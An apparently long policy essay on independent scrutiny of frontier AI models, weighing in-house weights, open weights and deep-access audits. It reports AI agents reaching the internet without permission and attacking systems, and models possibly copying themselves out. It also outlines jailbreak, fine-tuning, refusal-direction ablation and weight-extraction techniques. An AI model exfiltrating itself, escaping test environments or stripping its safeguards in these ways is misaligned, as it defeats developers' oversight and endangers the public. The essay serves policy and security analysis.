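Many employees care about safety for its own sake, and they can press for tests that make no commercial sense. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they defend the open culture they had worked in and mention that 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition on pacing AI development. They also write that their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to speak. Huo (2026) reports in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's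 commitment to safety* that the company denies punishing them for being outspoken and says they mishandled sensitive information. Whoever is right about the dismissals, employees' concern for safety is a weaker safeguard if they think that raising it could get them fired.

Employees at both OpenAI and Anthropic have told journalists that they fear their executives will put profit before safety (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). In the same article, OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. Such delays are better evidence than statements of principle, because they set back the company's own work.

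Reputation and liability put the most pressure on a company when harm appears quickly, people can trace it to the model, the victims can sue or take their business elsewhere, and the company can afford to pay. The attack on Hugging Face met the first two conditions, and the victim was a company well able to complain. Both pressures are weakest for harms that are hard to notice and for catastrophes. A patient who stays at home with worsening asthma because of a chatbot's advice may never learn that the advice was wrong, and neither may the family. A company with $20 billion to lose can pay for at most 10% of a $200 billion disaster, however strict the courts are.

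Incentives to invest in safeguards may also differ between companies. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI tested how much it would cost to get round the safeguards of four leading models and obtain help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for under $300. FAR.AI then proposed a minimum standard made up entirely of defences that other developers already used, so a lack of know-how probably doesn't fully explain the difference. The companies behind Grok and Gemini may have had less reason to pay for these defences, or may have thought their models less dangerous.

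### From finding a flaw to fixing it

A company with too little reason to look for flaws may still have enough reason to fix those that someone else finds. In the first example, the company that would bear 10% of the harm refused to spend $2 million on a test that would save it $1 million on average. If an outsider shows it the flaw, it faces an almost certain loss of $20 million instead of a 5% chance of one, and it will spend up to that amount on a repair. Outsiders who test at their own expense could therefore get many flaws fixed that the company would never have looked for. This is a better argument for outside access than the claim that developers do not care about safety.

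But the company won't fix the flaw if the repair and the delay would cost more than $20 million, even though society would gain from any repair that cost less than $200 million. Giving the outsider deeper access doesn't change this calculation, but letting her publish might, because customers and courts would then know about the flaw and the company would bear more of the harm.

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble well before the attack on Hugging Face. An internal team noticed agents going online without permission about a month before a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June. The staff on call investigated the alarm and decided that the evaluation could continue. OpenAI later wrote that, with hindsight, "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". Independent security researchers told The New York Times that the company had also at first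 disregarded their reports of holes in its computer systems.

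## The case for keeping weights inside the company

A developer can repair or withdraw a model for everyone only while it holds every copy. This is the main reason for a developer to keep its weights to itself, and it is a good reason even if the developer admits that it tests too little.

### What the holder of a copy can do

In 2023 Meta gave the weights of LLaMA to approved researchers, and the full model ended up on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Meta had no way to get it back. A 2026 paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, attributes the leak to human and technical errors and inadequate protection (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*).

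Anyone with a copy of the weights can also run the model without the developer's safeguards. Anthropic offers Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to organisations it invites. According to the blog ai.rud.is (2026), the two have identical weights, and Fable 5 differs only in having more classifiers that block dangerous requests. Anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore have Mythos 5 as well. Criminals already use open-weight models without safeguards. The maker of WormGPT, a chatbot for writing phishing emails and malicious software, said he built it by fine-tuning the open-weight model GPT-J on data about malware.

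Nobody can undo the release of a model's weights, which is a reason to test open-weight models with special care. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposes four evaluation approaches and reviews 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

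Open-weight models are only about three to six months behind the best closed ones, so keeping weights private mostly delays the spread of dangerous abilities. That delay can be valuable. When Anthropic's tests showed a leap in hacking ability, the company kept the model from general release until the safeguards for Fable 5 were ready. In the meantime, it started Project Glasswing, a joint effort to secure critical software. If the weights had leaked at the start, attackers would have had the model as soon as defenders did. A few months' lead probably helps less against biological weapons, because a vaccine takes much longer to produce than a software patch.

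### Each holder is another target

Suppose that thieves have a 5% chance of stealing a model from its developer during the model's useful life. The developer then gives copies to ten audit firms, which have weaker security, so that the chance of theft from each is 10%. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one copy gets out is

1 − 0.95 × 0.90^10 ≈ 0.67.

The figures are invented, but the probability of theft rises steeply with the number of holders under any similar assumptions, because a thief needs to succeed only once and can pick the weakest holder.

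*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the American research institute RAND, defined five levels of security. A summary of the same name by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study, mentions 38 distinct attack methods and attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states.

The weights have become more valuable since then, because developers now use their best models for their own research. Anthropic's staff rely heavily on Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" for coding and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The list of possible thieves has also grown. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) drafts requirements for RAND's highest security level and treats the models themselves as a threat, since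 they might try to copy themselves out of the company.

Developers' security has not kept up with the threat from governments. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a December 2026 *Financial Times* report on RAND assessments that put both companies at or just below level 3, which should stop cybercriminals but not government hackers. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. But in its own August 2026 risk report, Anthropic had described state attackers who use previously unknown software flaws as "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and added that no frontier developer could stop them.

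This weakness makes the developers' argument less convincing when the threat is a state. If a government can already take the weights from the developer, a copy at an audit firm only gives it an easier way to get them. The argument still applies to criminals, whom a developer at level 3 can keep out but a small audit firm perhaps can't.

Competitors can also copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. In distillation, they send the model huge numbers of questions and train their own model on the answers. American security agencies warned in September 2026 that six firms based in China had done this on an industrial scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Keeping weights private doesn't prevent distillation, because competitors can use the interface that the company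 sells to everyone. For the same reason, letting a few evaluators send questions adds very little to the risk.

### The money and the methods behind a model

Developers also keep weights private to recover what they spent. Suppose a company spends $3 billion on developing a model and then $1 billion a year on running it. It has to charge well above its running costs to get the $3 billion back. A competitor with a copy of the weights has only the running costs to cover and can sell the same service for less. If developers expected this, they would have trouble paying for the next model, including its safety work. Hurel and colleagues accept that a leak could compromise large investments in research. Google supported their project, though the views in the paper are their own.

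This is a strong argument against giving the weights to competitors, but a weaker one against showing them to an auditor whose contract forbids her to share anything. With an auditor, the methods behind the model may be harder to protect than the weights. A more recent RAND report notes that a company can keep weights on a few guarded servers, whereas knowledge of how to train a good model is spread across code, documents and people's heads. That knowledge can leak through a conversation or a glance at a screen. Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of helping a rival rebuild a model as high for access to training data and medium for reading the model's internals. On this point, a developer has more reason to worry about an outsider who reads its records than about one who measures activations.

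### One company that can watch and intervene

A company that runs every copy of its model can watch for misuse, close accounts and improve the safeguards. In a report on threats from December 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic (2026) describes cyber operations that used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company says it disrupted each one and shared intelligence with the authorities where appropriate. The report can include only operations that Anthropic noticed, so it does not show what share of misuse the company catches. But a developer would have caught none of these operations if the attackers had run the models on their own machines.

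A company that keeps its models' weights to itself can cut off people who misuse the models, as an incident in the spring of 2026 shows. A few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's API and used it to reach models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview without the classifiers that block biological requests. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company learned of this from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody took any weights. If the contractors had held a copy, Anthropic could not have ended their access.

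An outsider had to raise the alarm, however, and something similar happened with Anthropic's safety tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems after an outside firm's misconfigured test environment let them reach the internet. In a letter to the company, Rep. Casar's office noted that the earliest incident had gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. A company that alone holds its models' weights can monitor those models, but other people can't rely on it to do so well.

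A company that holds the only copy can also delay or cancel a release. OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Anthropic's decision not to release Model 2 is weaker evidence of restraint, because the company told Axios that the model was one of many exploratory versions it never meant to sell.

Finally, if only one company holds the weights, regulators and victims know whom to question. If ten firms have copies and one copy appears online, each firm can blame the others. Developers could reduce this problem by putting a different hidden mark in each copy, a defence discussed in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026). But knowing who is responsible is only useful if somebody can make that company act.

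### Working on the weights without taking them away

Most of these arguments are about giving outsiders copies of the weights, but there are several ways for them to work on a model that stays with the developer.

**On-site rooms** need the least new technology. The evaluator works on the company's premises, on a computer the company controls, and takes away only results its staff have checked. She can in principle run any test the company's researchers can, such as reading activations or fine-tuning a spare copy. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, prefer this arrangement to all others because the company keeps full control of the weights.

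Tlaie and Farrell nevertheless called it "currently unfeasible" for political reasons. No international body has the authority to inspect AI companies as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites, and governments may suspect foreign inspectors of spying. These obstacles apply to compulsory inspections across borders. Tlaie and Farrell acknowledge that a company can invite evaluators without waiting for a treaty. Charnock and colleagues add that other industries routinely use document rooms, escorts and personnel screening. The company still risks exposing whatever visitors see and remember.

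Remote interfaces let evaluators work off-site. They can run their code on the developer's servers, or upload examples and query a version of the model fine-tuned on them. Tools such as NNsight support this kind of work on large models. Developers have at various times let outsiders fine-tune closed models, adjust how tokens are selected and see output probabilities. As of January 2026, they had not given outsiders full white-box access to these models.

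Some outputs reveal more than they seem to. A typical model produces its logits by multiplying a list of d numbers, h, by a table of weights, W, with one row for each token in its vocabulary:

z = Wh.

If d, the width of the model, is 10,000 and the vocabulary has 200,000 tokens, each answer contains 200,000 logits that all depend on the same 10,000 numbers. Someone who collects slightly more than 10,000 complete sets of logits will find that the extra sets are combinations of the earlier ones, which reveals d. She can also recover W up to an unknown transformation. W has two billion entries, only 0.2% of the weights in a trillion-parameter model. Hurel and colleagues note that Nicholas Carlini and other researchers have stolen part of a commercial language model. Companies can make this harder by limiting the number of queries, returning fewer probabilities or adding noise, though the last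 two make the evaluator's measurements less precise.

An evaluator could expose her password or key through an ordinary mistake. Tlaie and Farrell's examples are storing login details carelessly, falling for a phishing email and posting a key in public. Accounts that expire automatically limit the damage. An evaluator could also misuse the access herself, for instance by asking a version of the model without safety training to help with a cyberattack.

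Secure hardware protects a computation even from the people who run the computer. Data stays encrypted until it enters a protected part of the chip, which processes it and encrypts the results before they leave. The chip can also produce a cryptographic proof of which program it ran. An evaluator with secret questions about pathogens could use this hardware to test a company's secret model without either side seeing the other's material. She could also check that she was testing the model the company claimed, which an ordinary remote interface does not prove.

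This technology is further from routine use. Tlaie and Farrell considered it the most promising way to keep a model's parameters private, but did not know in March 2025 whether it could work for models with billions of parameters. A year later, Thiergart and colleagues still found security gaps in commercial AI chips. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, memory protection depends on a separate processor, and chip makers exclude physical attacks from their security claims. An attacker might also combine several permitted operations to extract information that no single operation would reveal. Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on data while it stays encrypted, would in theory expose even less, but Tlaie and Farrell describe it as far from ready for modern language models.

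**Splitting duties** makes it harder for any one person to take the weights out of the company. The evaluator writes a test, one employee checks the code, another runs it, and a third checks the results for secrets. Charnock and colleagues also recommend a liaison, who arranges the work and answers questions. Companies can do all of this today. The evaluator can use any test the company agrees to run, but her work is slow because she has to repeat these steps to follow up a surprising result.

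An outside evaluator has to show the company her tests, and an employee who can remove secrets from the results can also remove findings that embarrass the company. When Anthropic published a risk report with some passages blacked out, it showed METR the full text and asked it to comment on whether the deletions were appropriate (Anthropic, 2025). Evaluators could ask for a third party to review deletions from their own results in the same way.

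### Limiting how fast data can leave

Someone who breaks into an evaluation server still has to get the weights out, and a company can make that very slow. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up 10^12 bytes, or a terabyte. Suppose that the only outgoing connection can carry 10 kilobytes (10^4 bytes) a second. Copying the whole model would take

10^12 / 10^4 = 10^8 seconds,

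or a little over three years. An evaluator's 10-megabyte file of results would take 1,000 seconds, about 17 minutes. By the time the thief had finished, anyone would probably be able to download a better model for free.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that limiting how much data can leave a data centre works against every kind of network attack, because if only 10 gigabytes leave, nobody can have stolen more than that over the network. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit, so that it holds even if an attacker controls all the software. The limit doesn't stop anyone from carrying out a disk, so the building needs guarding as well.

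A company has to account for compression when it sets the limit. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* warns that thieves could shrink the weights before sending them out. At a tenth of their original size, the weights would take under four months to steal. Lowering the limit to one kilobyte a second would bring that back to three years, but the evaluator would wait almost three hours for her results.

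The bandwidth limit also affects which tests are practical. Suppose a model has 100 layers, each producing 10,000 two-byte activations per token. That comes to 2 megabytes per token, or 2 gigabytes for a 1,000-token conversation, which would take more than two days to send at 10 kilobytes a second. An evaluator who wants to study thousands of conversations therefore has to analyse the activations on the company's side and export a summary. Thiergart and colleagues recommend this for any work that produces a lot of data. Their design puts fine-tuning and research on model internals inside the protected area with the weights.

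A limit of 10 kilobytes a second would be too tight for a public product, because it would serve only 50 people at once if each received about 200 bytes of text a second. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests compressing the replies, because text shrinks much more than weights do. Anthropic already limits outgoing data, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), which recommends combining such limits with monitoring and identity checks. An evaluation server with a handful of users is much easier to protect with these limits than a service with millions.

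Exit limits don't protect secrets that take up little space. A page describing a new training method is about three kilobytes and would take a third of a second to send out.

### What two studies of access conclude

Charnock and colleagues studied access for testing dangerous capabilities and found that the main difficulties are leaks and the demands on a company's staff. They conclude that technical safeguards and methods from other industries can probably deal with both. They consider grey-box access with substantial information "clearly within reach" for frontier developers. They think white-box access carries the greatest security risk, but expect on-site work or a remote interface to reduce it.

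Hurel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by studying security. In late 2025 they held three workshops with 39 experts in all and rated how much each type of access adds to risks such as theft, tampering and accidental exposure. Every type carried some risk. Sending questions and seeing evaluation results carried the least, and changing a model's internals carried the most. The researchers want protections that fit each kind of evaluation and reject a blanket restriction. In its summary, RUSI advises companies not to let security concerns get in the way of safety-critical tests.

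The highest risk ratings depend partly on how the company sets up the access. Reading a model's internals counts as a high risk for theft because someone might copy the weights directly, but an interface that returns only selected activations would not allow this. Changing the internals is dangerous largely because other people might end up using the altered model. If the evaluator alters a spare copy and the company deletes it afterward, customers never use that copy, although the evaluator could still use it to do harm while she has access.

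Neither study measured how often supervised access leads to a leak. Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative and say some of the threats are hypothetical. Many of their real examples don't involve outside evaluation, and in the LLaMA case the researchers had received copies of the weights. Charnock and colleagues relied on public information about what companies allow. The evidence that companies can control the risk therefore comes mostly from reasoning about how the safeguards work and from experience in other industries. It is reasonably good for remote grey-box access, which companies have tried, but weaker for white-box access.

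In the earlier example, giving copies to ten audit firms raised the chance of theft from 5% to 67%. If the firms worked on the developer's servers instead, and each connection added a 0.5% chance of theft, the total would be about 10%. Nobody knows the true risk per connection, but supervised access would be as risky as handing out copies only if each connection were as likely to lead to theft as a copy held by an audit firm.

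### Objections that survive without a copy

Three of the developers' objections apply only to handing over copies of the weights: that nobody can recall them, that the developer can't monitor how people use them, and that each copy gives thieves another place to steal the weights from. The concern about safeguards partly applies even when the company keeps the weights, because an evaluator may need a version of the model without safeguards, but the company can end her access to it at any time.

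Someone still has to supervise access by building the interface, checking the evaluators and reading the logs. Hurel and colleagues assign every technical control on their list to the developer. Charnock and colleagues warn that companies may have few people with the right experience, and that those people may be busy. Common standards would help, because developers and evaluators would not have to negotiate each evaluation from the beginning.

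Delaying a release probably costs a company more than the staff time needed to support an evaluation. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 working days is considered appropriate for most evaluations. Four engineers supporting an evaluation for 20 days at $2,500 a day each would cost $200,000. A company that lost $1 million in profit for each day of delay, as in the earlier example, would lose $28 million by delaying the release for those four weeks. It could let evaluators start on an unfinished version, but the model might change before release.

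Outsiders will also learn things by accident. An evaluator who works for several developers may unintentionally carry ideas from one to another, as Charnock and colleagues point out. Confidentiality agreements discourage her from sharing what she learned, but she will still remember it. A company can show her less, but that makes some tests impossible.

Outside tests can cause harm, as they did when Claude models reached the internet from a badly configured environment. That risk comes from letting a model use tools with its safeguards off, whether or not the evaluator can see the weights. Developers' own tests carry the same risk, as OpenAI found when its models attacked Hugging Face.

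Better security could make outside access harder to arrange. The network that Thiergart and colleagues propose has no connection to the outside world, so an evaluator could not log in remotely. She would have to work at one of the company's secure sites, without a phone, and either pass the most thorough background check or have an escort. They hope to make this level of protection possible by 2028 or 2029. If a company adopts it without planning for visitors, no outsider could test its models in depth.

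## The case for publishing the weights

A researcher who downloads a model's weights can test it without supervision, a login or the developer's approval, and the developer can't take the copy back if it dislikes what she publishes. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue that open-weight models therefore face outside scrutiny that closed models do not. They work for Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the open-weight GLM models.

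### What supporters of open weights argue

According to Tse and colleagues, publishing the weights lets regulators, academics and civil society groups check a developer's claims against the model itself. Testers can attack the model with the tools criminals would use, and researchers can repeat one another's experiments on exactly the same model. Experiments on closed models often can't be repeated, because companies alter and withdraw the models. A team that re-examined the Mount Sinai study of ChatGPT Health could not get the product in Australia and had to test six other models. With the weights, the team could have given the original model the same 60 cases, though perhaps not with its crisis banner, which may be separate software.

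Technology companies prefer to compare open weights with open-source software. In July 2026, 25 companies including Nvidia and Palantir signed an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It describes how programmers around the world could study, modify and improve open-source code that now supports most of the internet. Google and OpenAI added their names within days, although they sell mostly closed models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Anthropic had not signed. Some signatories have a commercial interest in open weights. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to people who run open models, whoever developed the models.

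Comparing published weights to open-source software overstates how much the weights reveal. A programmer can read source code and work out what each line does, but nobody can read a trillion numbers that way. Published weights are more like a compiled program, which people can run and experiment on without seeing its source code. The closest equivalent to source code is the training data and code, which most developers of open-weight models keep private.

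The argument about inclusion is stronger. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a survey that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, of which 30 offered the chips that AI needs. China and the United States had 49 of the regions with such chips, and the rest of the world had 52. Most countries can't train a leading model, but their researchers can download one, adapt it and repair it. If a model reveals protected data when someone asks in Khmer, a Cambodian university with the weights can retrain its own copy without persuading a foreign company to make Khmer a priority.

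Many of these researchers still cannot run the largest models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, the weights alone would fill 35 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Gomes accepts that organisations without such hardware would use smaller models, which are useful for local work but reveal less about what the most capable models do.

Gomes also argues that restricting access moves risk elsewhere, because people who can't get a model legally will turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers or unapproved tools, where regulators see less of what they do. He points to a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and to a survey in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited AI tools. This evidence concerns chips and office chatbots, so it doesn't show what people do when they can't download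 weights. People who run downloaded weights at home are also among the hardest users to monitor.

His own proposal is much less permissive than the paper's subtitle, which says restricting access may undermine safety. He wants chips that keep a signed record of large training runs, and he would tie models at roughly the current frontier to approved hardware to prevent unauthorised copying. A developer probably could not publish the weights of such a model.

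### What researchers found with public weights

Some flaws found in open models carry over to closed ones. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used gradients from Vicuna, an open-weight model built on LLaMA, to find strings of odd-looking text that made it answer harmful requests. When they tried the strings on closed models, GPT-3.5 answered most of the harmful requests they tested, but Claude 2 answered only about 2%. Vicuna's makers had trained it on people's conversations with ChatGPT, which may explain why its weaknesses resembled GPT-3.5's.

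Attackers can use the same method. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that they may look for vulnerabilities in an open model and then exploit them in a similar closed one, whose developer might have noticed them searching it directly.

Fine-tuning attacks also worked on both open and closed models. Gomes describes a 2024 study in which Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2, an open-weight model, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune. As few as ten harmful examples could compromise safety training, for less than $0.20 through OpenAI's API. Harmless training data weakened it too, so a company that adapts a model for its own customers may make it less safe by accident. Because OpenAI sold fine-tuning, the researchers could demonstrate the problem on its model without the weights. OpenAI could also respond by screening the examples or closing accounts,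 which Meta could not do for the copies of Llama-2 that people had already downloaded.

A third finding depended entirely on white-box access. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues looked inside 13 open-weight chat models to find out how they refuse harmful requests. They averaged each model's activations over a set of harmful requests and over a set of harmless ones, and subtracted the second average from the first. The result, r, is a direction in the space of activations. They then removed the part of every activation h that lay along it:

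h′ = h − (h · u)u, where u = r / |r|.

The models largely stopped refusing harmful requests when the researchers removed a single internal feature from their activations. Adding the feature made them refuse harmless requests too. This suggests that safety training had left much of the models' refusal behavior dependent on that feature, which an attacker with the weights could switch off without further training. The study did not establish whether closed models have the same weakness, because the experiment requires activations that their developers don't share.

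Public weights help even with simpler tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Anyone could notice this by chatting with the model, but a tester with her own copy can also rule out a filter on the company's website as the cause. She can't infer anything from this finding about closed models made elsewhere.

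### Where publication falls short as oversight

The open models available for study are usually weaker than the closed ones that worry people most. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the two in July 2026. On 70 short hacking tasks, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, and on a longer simulated attack it matched one that was nearly seven months older. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. More recent comparisons put it at roughly three to seven months, depending on the skill, which suggests that it has stayed short. A shorter lag makes open models more useful to safety researchers, but it also gives defenders less time to prepare.

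The weaker model can lack a dangerous ability altogether. UK AISI and CAISI tested whether models could exploit flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. According to TechInformed, Kimi K3 ran code of its choice in none of 41 tasks, while the most capable closed models did so in 20 on average. Researchers could not have used K3's weights to study how a model carries out such an attack or whether training can prevent it.

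The weights also cannot replace the training data and internal records, which usually stay private. In the Hugging Face case, investigators wanted OpenAI's documents, and publishing the weights would not have given them any.

Testing a published model covers only one version of it. Others will fine-tune it, merge it with other models or compress it, and Toh and Jain (2026) argue in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that a safety evaluation of the original does not cover these modified versions. By 2025 Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, too many for anyone to examine them all closely. A flaw in a popular base model may also persist in thousands of products, because each downstream developer decides whether to adopt a fix.

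Publishing the weights also doesn't ensure that anyone will examine them. Testing becomes cheaper, but someone still has to pay for the staff and the chips, and outsiders have no more financial reason than the developer to prevent harm to strangers. Attention goes mostly to famous models. CAISI reported that Kimi K2 Thinking got only a tenth as many Hugging Face downloads in the month after its release as DeepSeek's R1 had. A model with few users probably attracts few testers, though downloads don't measure scrutiny.

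### Waiting before release

A developer can publish a model's weights later but can't recall them once they are out, so it may be worth letting outsiders test the model first. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 through its own services on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. In the meantime, CAISI and UK AISI assessed the model's hacking ability. They found that it was well behind the best closed models, but that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Moonshot then released the weights.

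Judging by that test, the release was defensible, because K3 added little to what attackers could already do. But Moonshot was free to ignore the result, and it left little time for testing. When it launched K3.1 Pro on 23 October, it again offered the model through its own services first. It published the weights eight working days later, on 4 November, well short of the 20 working days in the European code of practice. A staged release could allow that much time if auditors got access before the public launch, or if the developer made publication depend on their findings instead of a date.

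Toh and Jain propose open weights for educational models and tighter conditions as research models become more capable. They would withhold models at or near the frontier from public download indefinitely. Independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, would decide which category each model belongs in. Small laboratories and universities would keep most of the benefits of open weights, but outsiders could not examine the most capable models unless they had controlled access that included the models' internals. The plan would also need international support, since a developer in a country that did not take part could publish an equivalent model.

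### Removing dangerous material from training

Moonshot tried to make K3.1 Pro safer to publish by training it on less material about hacking. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company had noticed the model getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws as training progressed. It traced the improvement to security content in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

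The company then compared the released version with one trained without the cuts. In each task, the model received a short hint, a working copy of a program with a recently disclosed flaw, and the program's source code. It had three attempts to make the program run code the model supplied. The version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%.

Removing the hacking material from training lowered the share of tasks the model solved from 90.5% to 81%, but the older K3 had solved only 33.3%, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Without the cuts, the new training would have added about 57 percentage points, and the cuts reduced that gain by fewer than ten. A model that is good at programming in general seems to learn much of what it needs for hacking even without the hacking material.

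Moonshot told reporters that it did not want its open releases to push forward "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), but it did not claim to have made the model harmless. By Moonshot's own count, a rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7% on the same test. K3.1 Pro would have beaten that score without the cuts, but as released it gave attackers little that they could not already download, at least on this measure. Moonshot also argues that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review.

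Outsiders can now run their own hacking tests on the released model. They can't confirm how much the cuts achieved without the checkpoint that scored 90.5%, which Moonshot has not published. The figures also don't measure how easily someone could restore the missing skill by fine-tuning the model on hacking material. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends testing open models after this kind of malicious fine-tuning, because their users can do it at any time.

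Filtering may work better if a developer does it from the start. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites evidence that models resist misuse more robustly when developers remove harmful topics from the first and largest stage of training. K3.1 Pro began as a finished K3, so Moonshot's filtering could not remove what K3 had already learned. Filtering also suits some subjects better than others. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous pathogens without making its model worse at most jobs, but hacking is harder to filter out because it requires many of the same skills as programming.

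### American policy on open weights

In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. According to Toh and Jain's summary, the NTIA recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor the risks and act as models improved.

The United States has no general restriction on publishing model weights. A June 2026 executive order called for a framework for testing advanced models before release, but ruled out using that provision to create a mandatory licence. The resulting framework is voluntary and covers only closed models, according to *Scoop* (Axios, 2026). In August, officials told AI companies that they were considering extending it to open-weight models (Mitchell, 2026, *SCOOP*). The government had not published the framework by mid-October,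 when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said it was still unclear which models it covered.

The government has left out open-weight models, for which testing before release matters most. If it finds a serious flaw in a closed model a month after launch, the developer can still withdraw the model, but no one can recall weights that others have already downloaded. There is some reason to start with closed models, because the most capable ones are closed.

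Congress has paid more attention to where open models come from. In November a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and another panel found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and recommended building an American alternative. In December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, emphasising lower costs for industry (Dille, 2026).

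## The case for outside audits with deep access

Publishing a model's weights reveals little of what is in the developer's records, and the weights of the most capable models mostly stay private anyway. An auditor can examine both the weights and the records in confidence. Investors already rely on this arrangement when they read a company's accounts. They never see the invoices, but an accountant who has seen them signs a statement on whether the accounts are fair.

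Brundage and colleagues propose something similar for frontier developers that keep their weights private. Independent auditors would check a company's safety and security claims against confidential evidence and publish their conclusions. The board, senior executives and, in some cases, a regulator would receive the full report. Everyone else would get a summary that the auditor had confirmed was fair. Brundage and colleagues don't think greater openness could replace these audits, because companies have good reasons to keep some details secret and many of those details take an expert to interpret.

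Supporters of these audits want auditors to examine the whole company, because testing one model can miss problems elsewhere. The public chatbot might be well behaved while staff use a more powerful model with fewer safeguards. The company might change a filter a week after the test, or protect its public interface but leave the weights on a server that thieves can reach. The audit would cover deliberate misuse, models that go wrong by themselves, theft, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots. If the company withheld something without a good reason, the auditor would count that against it, as financial auditors do.

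### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit report need to know how thorough the audit was. Brundage and colleagues therefore define four AI Assurance Levels, which differ in what the auditor sees and what she has to take on trust. They also estimate the costs, though with what they call very high uncertainty.

A level 1 audit ("limited assurance") covers one system and lasts from a few weeks to a few months. The auditors query several versions of the model through an API, see its chain of thought and logits, and can switch the safety classifiers on and off. They read some internal documents and interview key staff, but they accept most of what the company tells them without verifying it. They might conclude that three weeks of testing turned up no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. They could not rule out an ability that takes more skill to elicit,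 or an undisclosed second model. Such an audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000, and some recent assessments have reached this level.

A level 2 ("moderate assurance") audit takes months and might cost $1 million or more. The auditors have grey-box access to several systems, can remove every safeguard, read samples of the training logs and interview staff in several departments. They repeat some of the company's own tests to check that it ran them as described, and they confirm that the model they are auditing is the one customers use. This would catch sloppiness and cherry-picked results but probably not careful fraud, because the auditors still assume that the parts they sampled are typical and that nobody is deceiving them. They could conclude, for instance, that the company followed its own release rules for a particular model. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues expected such audits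 to become possible by mid-2026. They recommend level 1 for frontier developers in general and level 2, as a near-term goal, for the most advanced.

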